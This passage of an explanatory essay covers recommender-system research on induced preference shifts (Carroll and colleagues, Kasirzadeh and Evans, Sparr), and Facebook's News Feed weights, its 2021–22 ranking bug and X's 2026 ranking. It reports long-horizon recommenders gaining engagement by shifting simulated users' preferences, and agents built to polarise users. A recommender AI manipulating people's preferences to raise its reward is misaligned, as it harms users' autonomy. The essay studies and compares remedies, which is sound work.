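Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rules for how their simulated users' preferences change. Nobody knows those rules for users on a real platform, so *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning them from past interactions. A platform could then predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences.

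They represent a user's preferences at time *t* by a vector uₜ and an item by a vector xₜ. The item's engagement value is the product uₜ·xₜ. In their simulation, preferences and items are both points on a circle. An item's value is 1 if it is at the same angle as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at right angles to them, and −1 if it is on the opposite side.

A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from the lists they have seen and the choices they made. An assumed choice rule uses this estimate to predict what the user will pick from the next list. Training corrects the network by comparing the prediction with the actual choice, so the platform never needs to observe preferences directly. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program uses it to generate a list, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives the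 expected path of the user's preferences over time.

The forecast depends on the choice rule, which the researchers must supply. They report that estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed rule was moderately wrong and became less accurate when it was further off. Errors in the rule also tended to worsen predictions of users' choices, and a platform can check those predictions against what its users do.

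A forecast alone does not show whether a change is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues therefore define "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and measure how far a recommender departs from them. They use two reference points. One is the user's starting preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender, which they call natural preference shifts. The distance from either is

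D = Σ (uₜ·xₜ − uₜ(safe)·xₜ)

The distance D compares the value of the user's choices under their current preferences and under the safe preferences. Suppose a recommender moves a user's preferences from 130 degrees to 270, and the user then chooses an item at 270. The item has a value of 1 under their current preferences but −0.77 under their starting preferences, which serve here as the safe ones, so the choice adds 1.77 to D. Subtracting a multiple of D from the reward penalizes the recommender for causing such changes.

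### Short, long and penalised horizons

Carroll and colleagues' simulation represents preferences as angles. Users start at around 130 degrees and can drift towards 80 or 270. They adapt partly to what they expect their feed to contain, which makes their preferences easier to satisfy. Given one item that matches their preferences and one at right angles to them, a user at 270 degrees would pick the match 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a user at 80. A recommender can therefore earn more engagement by moving people to 270.

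The table shows the total value of users' choices, averaged over 1,000 runs. Each row gives the value of the same choices under the users' current preferences, their starting preferences, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
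| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one. Both shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but the long-horizon recommender shifted them much further. Its users ended up choosing things that were worth almost nothing by their starting preferences.

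The penalty kept users of the long-horizon recommender much closer to both reference points, but engagement fell by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but the penalised system produced less engagement than even the plain short-horizon one, and few companies would accept that without pressure. The penalised system's choices also suited users' starting preferences better than their current ones, so a user whose tastes had changed would have found the feed somewhat out of date.

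In those runs the researchers trained the recommenders on the simulated users themselves and evaluated the results with full knowledge of how preferences changed. When they trained the recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalty reduced engagement by about 14 per cent and still prevented most of the shift. The learned model was less reliable for evaluation. Its estimate of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's score on natural preferences was 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The penalised system still ranked as safer on the model's estimates, but a platform that relied on them would have greatly underestimated the change.

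### When influence becomes manipulation

Both groups acknowledge that their simulated users are much simpler than people. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which a long-horizon system could gain by changing preferences, and they note that real settings may not offer the same opportunity. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, a single opposing article can make a user more partisan. If each such article multiplies a strong partisan's chance of clicking on their own side's articles by 1.1, six would raise that chance from 40 to 71 per cent.

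Experiments with real users suggest that such changes are possible but slower. The short sessions on the imitation YouTube site had no detectable polarising effect, while the seven-week trial on X did shift some political views. Neither study compared short-horizon with long-horizon training, so they do not show whether rewarding later engagement makes the effect stronger. A platform could test this by giving two groups recommenders that differ only in the discount factor and surveying both about their interests for several months.

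Even a clear effect would not show that the influence was wrong. Every recommender affects what people come to like, as do teachers, friends and bookshops. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition, a policy is tampering if it takes advantage of its power to change people, whether the change is good or bad. A recommender that shows a beginner simple chess videos so that they will enjoy harder ones later would count as tampering. A short-sighted system that makes people more extreme as a side effect might not, since it would recommend the same things if preferences were fixed.

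Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, considers operators who change opinions on purpose. His simulated agents include one designed to polarise users and one to depolarise them, though he does not claim that any platform does this now. Both agents change what people believe without asking them, so both would fail a standard based on consent. The depolarising agent might still pass a standard based on outcomes, since many people would welcome a calmer public debate.

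Carroll and colleagues treat a departure from safe shifts as a reason to investigate, which lets them avoid defining harm. This is sensible for a first check, but it makes the choice of baseline very important. If someone develops an interest in politics through a friend or an election, a penalty for departing from their starting preferences would discourage the recommender from serving that interest.

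The natural baseline allows for change, but the random feed it relies on also influences users. In the simulation, it moved them towards 80 degrees, the opposite direction from the engagement-driven recommenders. Carroll and colleagues' ideal would be a person who could consider all the available content and choose freely how their preferences develop, but no such person exists, so they use random lists. These remove the recommender's strategy, but on a large platform they would be full of irrelevant videos in unfamiliar languages, and people might develop less than they would with no recommender at all.

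Estimating the natural baseline would also be harder on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues trained their model on 7,500 simulated histories, and about 40 per cent of the lists in their data were the evenly mixed list that the random recommender would show. YouTube has little data of this kind, because Chen and colleagues ruled out fully random exploration, which they considered likely to produce inappropriate recommendations. Years of earlier recommendations have also influenced the users in YouTube's logs. Carroll and colleagues trained a second set of networks to work backwards to a user's initial preferences and predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. These predictions were generally less accurate than the forward ones.

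### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is a shorter horizon. In the earlier example, showing an opposing article loses 0.3 of a click now and adds 0.04 to each later recommendation. Even if the session never ended, this would increase the total discounted reward only with γ above about 0.88. A developer could set γ lower without modeling anyone's preferences, but the recommender would then also undervalue the cooking lesson, which brings later clicks for a harmless reason. Carroll and colleagues' short-horizon system still shifted users' preferences, so removing the reward for planning does not remove the influence.

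Training with a short horizon may not be enough to make a recommender short-sighted if it also plans when it serves users. Matveev and colleagues' recommender can simulate a listener's responses to several possible sequences and choose the track with the highest predicted return. More simulation raised the predicted return without changing the policy's parameters. A developer who wanted a short-sighted recommender would also have to limit this search.

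Penalties can reduce a harmful shift whether it comes from planning or from a side effect, and they leave the system free to look ahead for other purposes. In return, they need a forecast of preferences, a baseline, and a decision about how much engagement to give up. Since D is itself a difference between two engagement scores, subtracting it amounts to taking a weighted average:

reward − νD = (1 − ν) × engagement by current preferences + ν × engagement by safe preferences

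Here ν sets the strength of the penalty. At ν = 1, the recommender gets credit only for what the user would have valued under the safe preferences. This is close to the score Farquhar and colleagues tested in the news simulation, and it has the same limitation, since ordinary recommendations can still change people.

Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that such objectives are ready for real platforms. A fixed model of a user's preferences becomes outdated, while a model that keeps learning from the user's behaviour will incorporate changes the recommender has caused. They suggest dividing the system by whose interests each part serves. The part that predicts what users want would optimise only for the short term, while the parts representing content producers or society could optimise for the long term. This would avoid long-term optimisation of user engagement, but they did not test it. A part rewarded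 for producers' future audiences could still increase its reward by changing what users like.

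## Facebook's News Feed, 2018 to 2022: changing weights and an unexplained failure

The simulated recommenders had a fixed reward, but Facebook changed the score weights of its News Feed, the personalised stream of posts on its home page, several times between 2017 and 2020. Its own researchers studied the results, and their findings became public in 2021 through a large collection of internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Gizmodo, which published some of the documents, described them as "unfiltered, if fragmented". Many are posts by individual employees. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of the company's integrity staff, who work on harmful content, explains why outsiders easily misread them.

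### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and they had been writing fewer original posts for years. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) quote a data scientist who later admitted that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams concluded that professionally made video was probably part of the problem, because people watched it without responding.

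In December 2017, Facebook drew up a plan to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), according to Metz, who reported on the documents for CNN Business. Facebook launched the change early in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the public the aim was to bring friends and family closer, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. In internal training videos and memos, the company also cited a fear that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

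MSI gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered these values depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. As on Instagram's Explore page, models predicted the interactions, and the system used the weights to combine the predictions into a score.

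Suppose that of every 1,000 people who see a post about a parking dispute, 50 will like it, 20 will click the angry emoji and five will write a substantial comment. Ignoring the multipliers, its score per 1,000 viewers is

50 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 300

Half of that comes from five people. A holiday photo that draws 120 likes, 15 "love" reactions and one comment scores only 225, although many more people responded to it.

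In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and set "love" at 2. If the comment weight stayed at 30, the dispute's score would fall to 200 and the photo's to 180. The dispute would still rank higher, because most of its lead came from the comments.

### What the new weights promoted

The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

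Publishers noticed the new incentives too. In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a Facebook official about a BuzzFeed post on things that white people are guilty of saying. The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal stories struggled to find readers. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

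Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

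These witnesses had their own reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a political party that has turned to negative campaigning may prefer to say that the ranking forced it to. Outside data are also hard to interpret. A security company found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence. Nieman Lab reported in 2019 that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent on Facebook, but cautioned that the same content might have become prominent without the ranking's influence.

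Facebook's internal research is stronger evidence, since its staff could see what the ranking distributed. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new weights favoured. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), the Washington Post's account of the reaction weights, reports that data scientists at the company also found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on false and toxic posts.

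Critics thought the Post made too much of the angry emoji. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the article's framing, and the Cato Institute points out that all the emoji had the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The weekly counts in a 2020 document were 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones. At five points per emoji, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from these three.

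The critics are right that angry reactions were a small share of all reactions on Facebook, but they were concentrated on certain posts. In the parking example, they supply a third of the score. A publisher choosing between a contentious post and a recipe would care about the points each could earn, not the average across Facebook. Comments and reshares, worth up to 30 points, probably mattered more than any emoji.

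### Corrections adopted and refused

Facebook changed the reaction weights three times after introducing them. The values below are multiples of a like:

| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 staff proposed cutting the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. Management stopped the proposal shortly before it would have taken effect worldwide, which a staff member later attributed to caution about treating emotions differently. One employee had called anger a "core human emotion", and another had argued that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Management changed its decision after research in 2020 found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts.

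Once the weight was zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, while their activity on Facebook did not fall. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes Facebook made to its signals in the same revision. For example, it stopped counting one-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed because even a single full stop had counted as much as 15 likes.

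A second dispute concerned "downstream MSI", a part of the score that raised a post's ranking if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The company had already reduced downstream MSI in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

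*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, one of the leaked documents, describes a test of more drastic measures for countries at risk of violence. For a month, 3 per cent of users in most of those countries would get one of three changes: a limit on the speed of reshares, a limit tied to the depth of the reshare chain, or the removal of downstream MSI for shares. Another 1 per cent would be the control group. The aim was to find which measure best reduced inflammatory content in a crisis.

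In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the downstream change to more kinds of content. According to her memo about the meeting, he was open to testing it but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

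Zuckerberg's condition made the correction hard to justify, because Facebook had to judge the fix by the same number the ranking had been built to raise. A change that prevented a 50-comment quarrel would lower MSI by 1,500 points, even if everyone involved would have been happier without the quarrel. Facebook could have used its survey results as a second measure, but under this condition better survey results could not make up for a material loss of MSI.

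The company disputed the wider charge that it had divided society. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the integrity team existed to find and reduce such problems.

### Mistakes and decisions

At times Facebook no longer knew what its system was doing, and at other times its managers understood a drawback and accepted it. These are easy to confuse because the feed looks the same in both cases.

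An employee raised the first warning in late 2017, before the launch, asking whether weighting reactions at five times a like would fill the feed with more controversial posts, according to an article carried by Canal Meio, a Brazilian news site. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* repeats the warning and adds that a staff member also expected more spam and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." So the company had considered the risk but had not measured how large the effect would be. James Barnes, who left in 2019, said Facebook had grown so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

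The staff do seem to have been surprised by how much the publishers and parties adapted. They also seem to have been surprised to learn in 2019 that demotion did not work on some posts, as they had believed it did. Demotion is Facebook's practice of lowering the score of a post that it suspects is harmful but does not remove. A typical demotion halved the score. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving such a score still left the post far above everything else in the feed. Facebook would have had to halve it about 21 times to bring it down to an ordinary level.

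By 2019, however, the company knew that angry reactions went disproportionately to bad content, and it kept their weight at four for months afterwards. In April 2020 Zuckerberg knew that reducing downstream MSI had helped with civic and health posts. The people who made these decisions could say what the system rewarded and could have changed it, so the decisions are not examples of lost control.

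It might still count as lost control if Facebook had become too dependent on the weights to give them up. The angry reaction is poor evidence of this, because the company eventually removed its weight without the loss of activity that managers had feared. The effect on activity of giving up downstream MSI is unknown, because the company did not make the wider change that Stepanov proposed.

To encourage people to broadcast live video, Facebook gave it a weight of up to 600, and an internal document blamed the weight for the extremely fast spread of several poor-quality videos. The company capped it at 60 immediately after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook could change the weight quickly, but it had chosen the original value with little idea of what it would promote.

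### The ranking failure

The clearest loss of control at Facebook began with a bug. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) is based on an internal report about what engineers called a "massive ranking failure". The bug was introduced in 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook meant to demote posts from accounts that had repeatedly shared false information, but those posts were getting up to 30 per cent more views worldwide.

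The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022, roughly five months after its first visible effect. The bug had existed for at least two years before they discovered it. During the failure, the system also did not demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The company, by then renamed Meta, had recently promised to stop recommending Russian state media. Meta classed the incident as a level-one "site event", one step below the level it reserves for emergencies such as a global outage.

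The internal report estimated that up to half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential "integrity risks". Meta disputed the importance of this. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) includes a statement from the company that the bug had affected only a very small number of views, because the great majority of posts are not eligible for demotion. Meta also said that other demotions, fact-checking labels and the removal of posts that broke the rules had continued to work. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, each with small, temporary increases in internal metrics.

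These claims can be compatible. A view exposed to a potential risk did not necessarily contain a harmful post, and a large percentage rise in something rare is still small overall. If repeat offenders normally received one view in a thousand, a 30 per cent increase would add 0.03 per cent to all views. On a feed with a billion views, that would be 300,000 extra views of posts that Meta had decided to suppress. Neither the internal report's percentages nor Meta's statement gives the actual number.

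Outsiders had little means of finding the bug. Protocol pointed out that Meta had closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts, to new users and had broken up its team. A rise in violent posts might appear in the company's quarterly reports, but readers could not tell how much of it came from a bug and how much from the war in Ukraine. Meta said that it "quickly applied fixes" after finding the root cause, which may be true, but finding the cause had taken months.

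Meta detected the symptom and eventually reversed it, but for about five months it could not explain why its ranking was doing the opposite of what the company intended. The incident supports a narrower conclusion than the title of Carpenter (2022), *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*.

### Why growth makes a ranking system hard to follow

Seven years earlier, engineers at Google had described how large learning systems get into this condition. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) uses the software term "technical debt", which means the extra work engineers face later because something was done quickly now. Sculley and colleagues argue that learning systems build up more of this debt than ordinary software because their behaviour depends on data as well as code, so an engineer cannot understand a change by reading the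 code alone. Seven of the paper's ten authors had also worked on the advertising model that McMahan and colleagues described.

Their first example is entanglement, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so altering one changes how much the model relies on the rest. Suppose a model predicts replies from a post's earlier comments and its angry reactions. If engineers stop counting one-character comments, the comment count becomes a better signal, and in its next training the model may rely less on angry reactions, even though nobody changed how it handles them. This happens with both batch and online training.

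Sculley and colleagues apply the same principle to settings and thresholds, and Facebook's demotions are a good example. Halving a score is a sensible penalty when most scores are in the hundreds. As boosts pushed some scores into the millions and beyond, the penalty stopped working for those posts, although no one had changed it. The paper recommends setting limits on what a system can do, as a cap on scores would have done, and sending an alert when the system reaches one.

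The second problem the paper describes is the undeclared consumer, a program that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. When the owners improve their model, they may damage a program they don't know exists. In a related example, a shop replaces its old product numbers but leaves them in its data, and a model continues to rely on them. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions fail.

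Meta has described the cause of its ranking failure only as a software bug, so we can only guess whether it was an example of this problem, but two features of the failure suggest it was. First, the bug was harmless for two years, perhaps because nothing important depended on the faulty part until 2021. Second, demotion failed for misinformation, nudity, violence and state media at the same time. Facebook must identify these in different ways, so the fault was more likely in a step that uses the results of all the detectors than in the detectors themselves. An engineer who tested each detector separately might have found nothing wrong.

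The third problem is the hidden feedback loop, in which two systems affect each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment firms whose trading models each respond to price changes caused by the other's trades. Facebook and BuzzFeed formed such a loop. Facebook's weights determined which BuzzFeed posts did well, BuzzFeed's staff studied their traffic and wrote more posts like those, and users' comments on them became new training data for Facebook. Facebook's engineers could see only their own half of the loop, and Peretti's email describing BuzzFeed's half arrived months after the launch.

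The paper also recommends the calibration check that Meta later ran on Instagram's models, but describes the check as far from complete. The check cannot detect badly chosen weights. It might also have missed the 2021 bug if the models predicted engagement accurately and the error came afterwards, when the system should have applied the demotions.

All of these problems can occur without a model that updates every minute, and there is no sign in the reports on the bug that learning caused it. A large ranking system written entirely by hand could have failed in the same way. Learning mattered more in 2018, when accurate predictions made the new weights more effective.

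### Meta's ranking in 2026

More internal documents came out in March 2026, in a BBC investigation republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The OECD's *Whistleblowers Expose Meta and TikTok's AI Algorithms Amplifying Harmful Content* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards, summarises the allegations. A former Meta engineer told the BBC that senior management had told his team to stop limiting "borderline" posts, which are harmful but allowed, because the company's share price was down and it was losing users' attention to TikTok.

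Matt Motyl, who ran ranking experiments at Meta between 2019 and 2023, supplied internal research on Reels, Instagram's short-video feature. It showed that bullying and harassment were 75 per cent more prevalent in comments on Reels than in comments on the main Instagram feed, and hate speech was 19 per cent more prevalent. Motyl said that safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to introduce a protection, and that those teams had reasons to refuse because toxic posts got more engagement. Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain.

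If the former employees are right, these were again mostly decisions people made. The report's most direct statement about lost control came from Ruofan Ding, who built TikTok's recommender until 2024: "We have no control of the deep-learning algorithm in itself." He said engineers saw each video only as an identification number and relied on other teams to remove harmful ones. His account describes how TikTok divided the work and is not evidence about Meta.

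As of March 2026, Meta's public description of Facebook's ranking system listed more than 100 prediction models that use thousands of signals. The system first ranks posts from friends, groups and pages, then adds recommended posts from elsewhere and, finally, advertisements.

Facebook's ranking system counted an angry reaction as five likes in 2017 and gave it no weight in late 2020. It now ranks a post lower if it predicts that the user will react angrily. Meta also asks users whether posts were "worth your time" and trains a model to predict their answers, which gives the ranking system a signal that does not depend on clicks or comments.

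Much of the 2018 design remains, though. Meta predicts whether the user will "meaningfully interact" with a post, and how many further comments or replies the post will receive if the user comments on it or shares it. The second prediction closely resembles downstream MSI. Meta places both in the group of models it uses most often to order the feed, and puts the "worth your time" prediction in the group below. Meta's account doesn't give the weights, so it is unclear how much a predicted argument in the comments still adds to a post's score.

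Users can ask to see more or less of a kind of post, which temporarily raises or lowers its score. They can also adjust how strongly Facebook demotes low-quality content, or open a separate tab that sorts posts by time. Meta gives outsiders access to public posts, a quarterly report on the most widely seen content, and copies of its reports to regulators. It says less about the signals it uses to demote posts, arguing that people would use the details to evade demotion. The 2021 failure was in demotion, so outsiders would still find it hard to notice a similar fault.

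## X's feed in 2026: one learned model in place of written rules

Facebook's ranking system grew so complicated that its engineers needed five months to find one bug. By contrast, X, formerly Twitter, now uses a single learned model to do most of the ranking for its "For You" feed. X published code for the new system in January 2026, and Social Media Today reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, claimed the algorithm had been "purely AI" since November 2025. Six months after the code was published, X's head of product announced that the system had been missing data about which users follow each other.

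### From a user's history to a score

Twitter's old ranking system used hundreds of inputs that engineers had designed by hand. One component, RealGraph, estimated how likely one user was to interact with another. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that Musk's AI company published with the new code, describes a simpler design. The new system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform, then ranks them all with a transformer adapted from Grok-1, an early xAI language model.

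A transformer is a neural network that processes each element of a sequence using information from the others. Language models use transformers to predict the next word from the words before it. In X's ranking model, the sequence is the user's recent activity, such as posts they liked, replied to or shared, followed by a post the system might show. The network learns which past actions matter for the new post. A reply to a cycling post last week might strongly affect the prediction for another cycling post but hardly affect the prediction for a post about tax.

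The model, called Phoenix, first helps to narrow the platform's posts to a few thousand candidates. It then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or block each one, among other actions. As on Facebook and Instagram, a post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions, with negative weights for actions such as blocking or reporting. Phoenix evaluates each candidate without information about the others.

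### What the single model did not replace

The guide, as quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, claims that X has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. Heuristics here are rules of thumb written by engineers. The claim is roughly right about the change in design, but the published code contains more hand-made decisions than the claim suggests.

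The score weights are the most important of these. X's 15 May update uses a weighted sum of 22 actions, with weights tuned by engineers, according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale. Its author had assumed after the January release that such a formula was gone. As in the earlier example of posts A and B, accurate predictions cannot determine what these weights should be.

Other rules remain because the model scores each post separately. If one author has written the five highest-scoring posts, the individual predictions don't account for the repetition, so a rule lowers the score of each additional post by that author. Another rule lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts containing words the user has muted. A video must also meet a minimum length to earn points for being watched.

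The May code also fetched extra information about each request, including the user's inferred topics and a measure of how much two people's mutual follows overlap. Someone had to choose to measure that overlap and decide how, so it is hard to distinguish from a hand-engineered feature. However, Machine Learning At Scale does not establish that Phoenix used the measure, since the code could fetch it without passing it to the model.

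### What publishing the code lets people check

Musk promised in January to publish all the code X uses to recommend posts and advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The next substantial update came almost four months later.

Outsiders could use the early releases to study the order of the steps and the actions Phoenix predicted, but not to work out which of two posts would rank higher. X withheld the score weights in January "for security reasons" and still had not published them in May. It also kept the training data and the live model's parameters private. The model it released in May had only two layers and vectors of 256 numbers, according to an anonymous analysis, *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026). In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency,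 researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called the January code "redacted" and objected that it gave the false impression that people could use it for an audit.

TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that on 15 July Musk promised to open-source X's entire codebase after a security review, and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches the released code.

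The 13 August release was much more useful than its predecessors. It made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger and included the score weights, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began testing a tool that shows some users whether their account or posts carry labels that limit their reach. However, Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not learn to evade them.

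Before the August release, X let outside researchers train and run Phoenix, which ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) describes as a test of its transparency. They succeeded, so the code is complete enough to run. But as with TikTok's, the code alone does not show what the live model has learned, so the researchers' copy might make different choices.

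The most systematic study of the gaps covers the 2025 update of X's older repository. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced each decision backwards from the finished timeline through about 615,000 lines of code. They marked a dead end wherever code in use depended on something that X had not published. Before marking one, they checked that the live pipeline could reach the code. Without that check, 36 references in code left over from 2023 would have looked like dead ends.

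They found 13 real ones. For some components, an auditor could read the logic but not the setting used in production. For example, the code gave a factor of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, but X could override it without changing the public code. The component that attached Grok's annotations to posts was harder to inspect, because an auditor could see which labels Grok returned but not how it chose them. The code gave only the name of a list of "evergreen" posts. Most of the parts that filtered and ranked posts were among the hardest to inspect, and the addition of Grok in 2025 made this worse.

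These counts do not apply to the 2026 repository, where the August release filled some similar gaps. But Bekavac and Mayer also point out that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, however much it publishes. Musk's promised third-party check would address this if the reviewers could inspect the live servers, their settings and the trained model.

### The missing friends

On 13 July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced "a small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals (people they follow who also follow them). He wrote that X had noticed data on mutuals "was missing from the algo", so friends had appeared less often in users' replies. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that he thought this had made the reply section feel like a "battleground" full of strangers. He also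 expected the change to help groups form around shared interests.

X fixed the problem with a rule. In August, Bier explained that the company had given predicted replies "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post". In the weights published that month, a predicted like was worth 0.5 points and a predicted reply 5. Such a boost added 15 points to a predicted reply between mutuals, for a total of 20.

Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply. An insult from a commentator the user follows has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply:

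| | Likes | Replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator's insult | 0.02 × 0.5 | 0.04 × 5 | 0.21 |
| Friend's photo, no boost | 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.01 × 5 | 0.10 |
| Friend's photo, with boost | 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.01 × 20 | 0.25 |

The boost puts the photo first without changing any of the predictions. An increase from 5 points to 20 is fourfold, not fifteenfold, so either Bier was describing the extra 15 points loosely or X had changed the number before it published the code.

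Bier claimed that the boost had reduced ragebait, posts designed to provoke anger, by an "order of magnitude". He did not define ragebait or give supporting figures, so the claim is hard to assess. A tenfold reduction would also be a remarkable result for a small tweak, and would mean that much of the hostility in people's feeds had been due to one number.

The blogger thezvi describes a small outside check in *Twitter Thoughts For You*. He had an AI model count how many of the first 300 items in his feed came from accounts he followed, and the share rose from 27 per cent before the change to 37 per cent after it. The increase of about 30 posts is probably too large to be chance, but it comes from one person's feed on two occasions. The count also covered everyone he followed, while the boost applied only to those who followed him back. He thought the feed had improved greatly and reported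 that other users were pleased too.

### A data fault, a blind spot or a missing check

The trade press mostly treated the episode as an ordinary fault. MediaPost's *X* (2026) called it a coding glitch that had been fixed, and Social Media Today concluded that a basic signal was missing from the code. Any large system can lose an input this way, and replacing hundreds of inputs with one model creates many chances for it to happen. X might have lost the data when it retired the parts of the old system that handled relationships between users, but it has not explained the cause.

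The May code complicates this account because it already fetched the overlap between people's mutual follows. But that overlap doesn't show whether two people follow each other. It can be small for old friends with different interests and large for strangers in the same profession. So X could still have lacked the data in the form it needed, even though something similar was available.

In principle, Phoenix could have made up for the gap by learning to rank a friend's posts higher when the user's history showed frequent replies to that friend. But once the feed showed fewer posts from friends, there was less evidence that people wanted them, as with the neglected topic B in the earlier example. A user's own history also does not show who follows them back.

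Better data alone might not have reduced ragebait much. Bier identified the prediction of replies as its largest cause, and said X knew that angry replies led people to see more of it. Even if Phoenix had predicted those replies perfectly, the formula would still have given an angry reply to a stranger the same value as a friendly reply to a friend. X had to change the formula to correct that.

The most serious reading is that nobody was checking. X did eventually notice that the data was missing, but it has not disclosed how it noticed or how long the data had been missing. thezvi's count took one person and an AI model, so X could easily have tracked the share of posts from mutuals across all its users every day. Either X did not track it, or it did and was slow to act. The model's predictions of clicks and replies would have looked accurate throughout.

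The evidence fits a data fault that lasted because the learned model could not repair it and the routine measures did not reveal it. It doesn't show that X had lost the ability to correct its feed, since adding one term to a formula was apparently enough to fix the problem once the company understood it.

### Changes from October to December

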